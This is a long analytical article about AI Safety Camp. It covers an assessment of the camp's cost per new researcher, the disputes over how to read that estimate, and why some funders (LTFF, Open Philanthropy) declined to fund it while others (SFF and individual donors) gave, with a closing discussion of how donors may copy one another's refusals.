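These prices don't include the participants' time. The 130 participants gave up about 75 hours each, which comes to nearly 10,000 hours in total, or between 750 and 1,500 hours for each new researcher. Many of them presumably enjoyed the camp or learnt something, but Holton and Yagudin assumed that it does participants no harm.

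### Payment and personal ties

The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, using separate funding. Both of Arb's directors, Leech and Misha Yagudin, had taken part in the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the investigation. However, Yagudin is a co-author, and the directors and organisers could comment on a draft.

In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one reader argued that people can rarely say something strongly negative in public about whoever is paying them. Linsefors replied that the payment was a one-off and that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, largely to test their own beliefs. The response was that people feel indebted even when they expect no more money, and that Arb also has other clients to think about. Ellen agreed, and advised people to be somewhat skeptical of the assessment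 and look for unsound premises.

The publication counts are fairly reliable, because anyone with the list of participants could repeat them. The payment is a bigger concern in the step from 21 people to eight, where someone had to judge whose career the camp had plausibly changed. Arb named only two of the eight, so outsiders can't check the rest. However, Holton wrote that he had expected to find almost no real career changes and was surprised by how many there were. He also published the unfavourable estimates alongside the others.

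### One rate for several different camps

In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Jan Kulveit objected that the editions had differed so much in format, leadership and participants that nobody should evaluate them as one thing. Holton shared this concern and therefore trusted the survey less than the data on editions four to six, which were more recent and all online. Leech added that the results probably don't generalise to other editions.

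Those three editions also differed from one another. The fourth had moved online in a hurry, and established mentors proposed the projects in the sixth. None of the three used the current format, and the number of team members grew from 32 in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth. A larger camp with a lower bar might bring more new people into the field, because fewer of its participants would already be on their way there. It might also attract people who try one project and leave. Oliver Habryka of the LTFF also had doubts about using past results to predict later editions.

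### Few papers, and a few people who matter most

In his reply to AI Safety Camp's appeal, Thomas Kwa also pointed out that only two of the papers the organisers listed were from after 2021. One was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other was at a conference workshop. This seemed to him a poor record for a programme whose latest finished edition had 52 participants.

Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped. Linsefors said the list covered only what teams produced directly, while most of the value comes from what people learn and do afterwards. She gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who has many later publications. Ellen pointed to about 50 outputs, counting blog posts, and invited people to judge them.

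Kwa judged one camp project, a post on limiting how hard an AI system optimises its goal. He thought it was slightly worse than one of his own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks, and guessed that the camp team had spent 24. A team member estimated 12 to 15 person-weeks, with much of that time spent learning the subject. That is a reasonable result for beginners, but it supports Linsefors's view that the projects are mainly training.

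Later editions have produced more. In a list of results from the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp describes 27 projects. One team found that larger language models revise their stated beliefs more consistently with the rules of probability when given new evidence. Another tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity and found that simple classifiers did about as well as asking a second model to judge the text, which matched the findings of a paper Apollo Research produced at the same time. Two people on a project led by the alignment researcher Abram Demski became co-authors of his paper. Other results were less substantial, such as small correlations between brain signals and a language model's activity, which the team said needed more experiments. One campaign team handed out flyers in San Francisco for three months.

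These results contradict Kwa's suspicion that recent teams produce almost nothing, but they don't measure the quality of the work, which he also questioned. The organisers also say that projects led to follow-up grants and full-time jobs, but not how many.

Kwa's other objection is harder to answer. Research impact is very unevenly spread, so he thought the total value of former participants' work matters more than how many of them become researchers. This conflicts with Arb's model, which assumes that productivity has a ceiling. If one person's work is worth more than everyone else's combined, whether the cost per researcher is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the camp produced that person.

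Linsefors agreed that this mattered. She said the camp has some very successful alumni, and that having none would be a major strike against it, but she was less sure how far they would have got without the camp. The people who do best after the camp are often those who were most likely to succeed anyway. Bushnaq's account of his own career is useful evidence that this was not true of him. Hobbhahn's is weaker, since he said only that the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety.

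### Is a new researcher good value?

Holton and Yagudin compared spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher with spending about $80,000 to fund an existing one for a year. They don't explain the $40,000 figure, which is above their headline range. Holton guessed that creating new researchers was the better use of money, especially if governments or companies pay for their later work. The advantage is smaller if the same funder has to keep paying the new researchers.

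Ryan Kidd called this a false equivalence if funders can't have one without the other, since a good independent researcher has to come from somewhere. He also said Arb should have counted people who learn to lead projects at the camp. Holton accepted that programmes at different career stages complement each other, so their costs per researcher aren't directly comparable. He thought the effect on project leads was worth a follow-up study.

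Another commenter suggested comparing the camp with student programmes that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had evaluated. CAIS counts "quality-adjusted research years". Each is a full year's work, done now, by an average research scientist at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Holton assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten such years, which gives 333 years per $1 million.

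Joel Becker replied that this was far too optimistic. CAIS counts a research engineer as a tenth of a research scientist and discounts future work by 20% a year. At that discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of work done now. Holton revised his estimate to about 75 per $1 million by counting ten years of work as about 4.5, assuming that half the new researchers would be scientists, and ignoring the engineers. He added that a three-year delay before people start would halve the estimate again.

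For comparison, CAIS estimated 340 for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university and 19 for a summer course. The camp's 75, or about 38 with the delay, falls between the last two. Holton's figure is much rougher than the others because he didn't adjust for the researchers' ability or the relevance of their topics. A few reasonable corrections cut his first estimate by almost 90%, so the camp's rank deserves little weight.

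### A second report and later editions

Linsefors expected Arb's second report to also include interviews with the camp's most successful former participants. It is unclear whether Arb published it, or whether anyone has evaluated the camp's editions since. ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for AI safety work, has published impact reports on its two latest rounds. The 26 people who attended in person in May and June 2026 rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, though that doesn't show what they would have done without the program.

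An obvious next step for the camp would be to repeat Arb's search for participants' publications with the ninth edition, which was the first anywhere near the size Arb assumed. That edition ended in April 2024, so its participants have already had longer to publish than those from the sixth edition had when Arb looked them up.

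## Why some funders declined and others gave

Oliver Habryka of the LTFF seems to be the only person who turned the camp down on behalf of a funder and publicly explained his reasons in any detail. SFF sent brief feedback, and Open Philanthropy ruled out one explanation without offering another. The other explanations are guesses by the organisers, former participants and donors.

### The LTFF's change of mind

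Habryka supported the camp for years before he advised against it. He explained the first grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on that spring's awards, *April 2019* (2019). Participants had told him broadly good things, and the cost looked small next to the likely benefit, but he wasn't sure that earlier camps had achieved much. He recommended a second grant with more doubt, saying that he expected little of most work of this kind and hadn't looked closely enough at the camp to think otherwise. His biggest concern was that participants got too little feedback from experienced researchers.

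He investigated the camp more thoroughly before the $85,000 grant in 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund described itself as the camp's "most central and reliable funder". He surveyed some former participants and talked to others who had gone on to do promising work. As far as he could tell, the mentoring had barely improved. But some people reported very large benefits, and everyone he contacted thought the camp was at worst slightly less useful than what they would have done instead. There were also few similar programmes, so the camp wasn't crowding out a better one.

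By January 2024 he had changed his mind. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he said he had assessed a later edition mainly by its research leads and their teams, because the new format depended on them more. Almost none of the leads or their research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against funding the camp. He still felt good about the earlier grants, but he thought the leads were markedly worse than in past years, so he wouldn't assume later camps would do as well.

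Habryka thought this was the 2023 edition, but the LTFF funded that one. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $72,500 for its participants' stipends, which the fund approved in December 2022. He probably had the year wrong. The organisers reported in their December 2023 appeal that an evaluator wasn't very interested in most of their projects or in the "do not build uncontrollable AI" area, which fits the 2024 edition. If so, the LTFF paid for stipends for the 2023 edition and turned the camp down the next time. Habryka's colleagues may instead have outvoted him in 2022, but the grant list gives no reasons.

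### Was it just taste?

In a comment on Ellen's appeal for the eleventh edition, Linsefors called Habryka's view "one opinion by one person". She argued that the camp's openness produces both the projects he likes and the ones he doesn't. She wasn't sure why he hadn't minded this before, but thought the new format might have made him pay more attention to the projects, or he might just not have liked this set. She also pointed out that he had turned against the camp just as AI safety funding fell sharply.

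Habryka's earlier reports suggest another explanation. In 2021 he accepted the camp's weak mentoring partly because there were few alternatives. By 2023 the camp no longer relied on established mentors, while MATS, which provides them, had received $316,000 from the LTFF. He didn't give this as his reason in 2024, but the new format worsened the weakness he had worried about since 2019.

He doesn't fund only research he likes. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he recommended $220,000 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner despite disagreeing strongly with Turner's research direction, because Turner had done high-quality work within it. Most of the camp's leads have no such record, so funders have little besides the project to judge them by. Linsefors can't easily fix this, because she wants to give people a chance before they have a record.

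Her point about money has some support too. Bergal and colleagues raised the LTFF's standard at the end of 2022 and estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed it. By July 2023 they had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants that met the new standard. The camp could have lost its funding under these conditions without getting worse, though Habryka believed it had got worse, which may also be true.

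The LTFF's managers have since decided to close the fund. EA Funds has launched a new fund that also supports field-building, so AI Safety Camp may be assessed again there.

### Open Philanthropy's unexplained refusal

Ellen had three guesses about why Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the camp. Open Philanthropy's grant programmes were for things the camp didn't do, such as university courses and programmes for "highly talented" young people, so the organisers had made only a short request, in early 2023. He had also heard that another organisation had to pick research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked to get money, which he and Linsefors weren't prepared to do. And he had criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies that are trying to build AGI, in a style he admitted was "quite in your face".

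In a long 2025 critique of the camp's fundraising, a former participant who had founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary offered another explanation, that Ellen's public stances would make funding the camp "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that funds such programmes, who had evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in protests against AI had played no part in the decision and was quite unlikely to be a significant factor for any talent programme. The critic corrected the post.

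This reply gives no positive reason for the refusal, and it doesn't address Ellen's third guess, because criticising a funder is different from joining a protest. Poor fit is perhaps the likeliest of his guesses, since the camp deliberately avoids the kind of selection those programmes wanted, but the reply doesn't confirm it. Open Philanthropy evidently didn't object to everything connected with the camp, because it gave $200,000 to a policy project that began there.

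### Ellen's judgement and Forrest Landry

Thomas Kwa raised a more personal objection in January 2024. Ellen often shared the writing of Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer who argues that nobody could control AGI well enough to keep it safe. Kwa was 90% sure this writing was "obvious crankery". He quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the whole scientific community would probably agree, and pointed to a post that readers had voted down to −46. Kwa worried that someone choosing research projects couldn't tell crankery from good work, especially when many of the projects were theoretical, with no experiments to test them. He said he wasn't attacking Ellen's character.

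Ellen asked people to judge the argument rather than its reputation. He said that Anders Sandberg, a long-time research collaborator, had discussed it with Landry for six hours, and that SFF had given Landry $170,000. He argued that even someone 95% sure Landry was wrong should care about the other 5%, because learning that alignment is impossible would change what people ought to work on. He also admitted that he shouldn't have shared some of the posts, because they were too unpolished and made the reasoning hard to follow.

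Ellen is right that downvotes don't refute an argument. But a 5% chance is a reason for a few qualified people to check the argument before anyone promotes it widely. Sandberg's six hours show that he was interested but don't show that he agreed. Kwa said he didn't understand Ellen's summary and hadn't read enough of Landry's work to assess it directly, and he acknowledged that he was relying on other people's reactions.

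A donor has more reason to care whether any of this harmed the camp. Lucius Bushnaq said the 2022 edition was fantastic even though Ellen was posting "cranky technical stuff" then too. Another reader thought the criticism mattered less because Linsefors was responsible for most of the projects. That defence weakened when she stopped organising, although Robert Kralisch, not Ellen, now oversees the technical projects.

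Linsefors accepted that Ellen's image was getting in the way of funding, but said there would be no camp without him. She didn't expect pretending to be two separate programmes to help much. Donors who didn't want to be associated with the organisers could give anonymously, as some already had. Anonymity works for a private donor who worries about appearances, but it doesn't help a grantmaker that has to publish its grants, or anyone who shares Kwa's doubts about Ellen's judgement.

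### Would restructuring help?

The Hungarian organiser thought the camp had an excellent record and blamed its money problems on "sort of everything else". The organiser criticised Ellen's image and the camp's mixed aims, stipends, low bar for research leads and poor communication.

Some donors want to support technical research but not advocacy, or the reverse. The critic suggested a separate funding request for each. Ellen feared that the organisers would split into factions, each raising money for its own side, and he didn't want to be paid differently from Kralisch. Each organiser also spent at least half of their time on work for the whole programme.

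The organisers accept other restrictions. In a comment on Remmelt Ellen's repeated appeal, Linsefors invited donors to earmark money for stipends in low-income countries or for any other purpose. But if one donor pays only for technical projects, the organisers can spend more of their unrestricted money on advocacy. An LTFF manager had the same concern about a grant for a workshop run by the AI company Conjecture. Partly for that reason, he estimated that the grant was only a quarter as cost-effective as it might have been.

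Linsefors largely agreed with the complaint about stipends. By her figures, they made up 76% of the full budget and provided about 20% of the value. Taken literally, this means that a dollar spent on the rest of the budget does about 13 times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. The critic, who had received about $900 from the camp, thought the organisers should have kept such money to pay themselves for longer, since SPAR had shown that a part-time programme can succeed without stipends.

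By then the organisers had cut back. For the 2025 edition they offered $1,000 each to 42 participants from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests. Chris Leong, who led a project, said his stipend had eased his worries about money and let him concentrate on the work.

The first $70,000 sought in the 2025 appeal included no stipends, so stipends can't explain why donors didn't provide it. Leong suspected that the $300,000 goal discouraged people because it made a small gift look pointless, and that they overlooked the $15,000 minimum. The next appeal had a goal of $90,000.

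The critic also argued that weak projects make the camp less prestigious and put off the most competent potential leads. Linsefors replied that she wasn't trying to attract well-known researchers, who could find collaborators through MATS, SPAR or a post on LessWrong. She wanted to start worthwhile projects that wouldn't happen otherwise. Her reply is a good answer about leads, but funders also look at the list of projects, and Habryka based his decision on that list.

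The organisers had admitted in 2023 that they spent little time networking or explaining their views to funders, and blamed this for their situation. The critic suggested that they answer common objections in their appeals. Linsefors said it was hard to guess what people would misunderstand, but that they had started drafting something similar. She rejected Leong's idea of a more polished website because they had just moved to the platform that took the least work.

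Linsefors considered most of these suggestions speculation and wouldn't restructure the camp without more evidence that they would make a difference. The camp had survived every year by running what the organisers thought was the best programme, and she called this a pretty good record of getting funded. The record is weaker than that suggests, since the ninth edition went ahead only because she and Ellen worked unpaid. She had good reason not to rebuild the camp around other people's guesses about what donors want, but she could have tried a small change, such as separate budgets for a single appeal, to see whether more money came in. Leong warned that the organisers could only say so many times that this might be the last camp.

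### Why others gave

Bushnaq gave €5,000 in the first appeal and $5,500 in the next. He cited his own experience and said he thought four of the six people on the interpretability team he worked on at Apollo Research had attended the camp. That is a high share, but the team isn't typical, because part of its research grew out of his own camp project. He also thought that MATS and similar programmes were far too small for the number of people who needed training. He wasn't impressed by the usual funders and was inclined to ignore their views, because he believed they had repeatedly underestimated the camp since its first edition.

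Austin Chen gave $1,000 but expressed more doubts than praise. He wanted to reward people who had done good work, but he did not know the organisers or many participants and relied mostly on what he had read online. He disliked the polarisation he associated with campaigns to stop AI, and said he might even decide that getting AGI sooner would be good. He was also "quite confused" about why other donors weren't keener. Jay Bailey also gave $1,000, because he thought the camp turned money into AI safety talent more cheaply than anything else he knew of, though he said this was based largely on "vibes".

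Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the appeal its most prominent endorsement. He called the camp the gold standard for this kind of programme "by all accounts" and said he would start there if he were going to back one. He liked the format himself, but in much of his praise he was reporting other people's opinions.

SFF's feedback in 2024 was friendly too. According to Ellen, it included the comment "I'm a big believer in this project" and a general explanation that about 100 projects were competing for less money. So SFF's stated reason for not giving the camp a main grant that year was a shortage of money, not the camp's quality.

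The following year's round fits that explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend $10–20 million in 2025 but recommended $34 million, including $200,000 for the camp. Its evaluators worked in three groups, and the fund added up what each group recommended, plus an amount based on the average of all the evaluators. The camp's entire $200,000 came from one group, the Freedom Track. MATS got $289,000, all from the Main Track.

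The Freedom Track's three evaluators included Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, who had given the camp $200 and credited it with supporting her own projects. SFF's announcement doesn't show how each evaluator rated the camp. The camp probably also gained from taking part of the money as a matching pledge, because SFF's system boosted applicants who did. But this system helps an unusual project mainly because the project needs only a few enthusiasts, whereas it could easily get nothing from a funder where a single sceptic evaluates each application.

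### Donors who wait for one another

Kwa's suspicion that funders had some good reason to decline is sensible if they had examined the camp, but it could be badly mistaken if they were copying each other.

Suppose a funder declines a programme only because it has run out of money. A donor who doesn't know this thinks there is a 70% chance that the programme is good, and will give if the chance is at least 60%. She believes that funders who investigate turn down 40% of good programmes and 90% of bad ones. She assumes that this funder investigated, so her estimate falls to 51% and she declines too, without investigating. A second donor with the same beliefs hears about both refusals, treats them as independent judgements, and ends up at 32%. Neither refusal was evidence about the programme, so both donors should have stayed at 70%.

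Some of this probably happened to the camp. The Hungarian organiser had talked to dozens of people at conferences who thought it was great but didn't know why it lacked funding, and this made them somewhat less confident in it. The critic also deferred to others, accepting that the bar for leads was too low because enough knowledgeable people had said so. Linsefors complained that people keep assuming anyone who can't get funding in AI safety must have something wrong with them, when in her view funders just have particular tastes.

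The big funders' refusals were also less independent than they looked. In 2023 the organisers said the same evaluator had handled their applications to the LTFF and SFF. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy.

But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Habryka and Open Philanthropy did evaluate the camp. In the January 2024 discussion, a grantmaker who had decided against it agreed with Bushnaq that little can be inferred about a project from its failure to get funding. If donors mostly followed one another, one donor's support should also have attracted others. But the eleventh edition's appeal raised less than the tenth's, and the twelfth's started slowly on Manifund despite SFF's recommendation, although money was coming in elsewhere.

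To find out how much donors copied others' refusals, someone could ask those who declined what they had read about the camp, when they decided, and whether they knew then that others had said no. If most had looked only at the list of refusals, that would be good evidence of copying. In a future appeal, the organizers could test this more directly by telling only a random half of potential donors about the earlier refusals and comparing how much each half gave.

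Manifund's refundable pledges solve part of the problem, because no donor has to risk being the only one to give. A donor named Jason shared Chen's confusion about the missing funders but offered $500. His offer would take effect only if other people together pledged about 30 times as much, and he reasoned that those funders' absence would worry him less by then.
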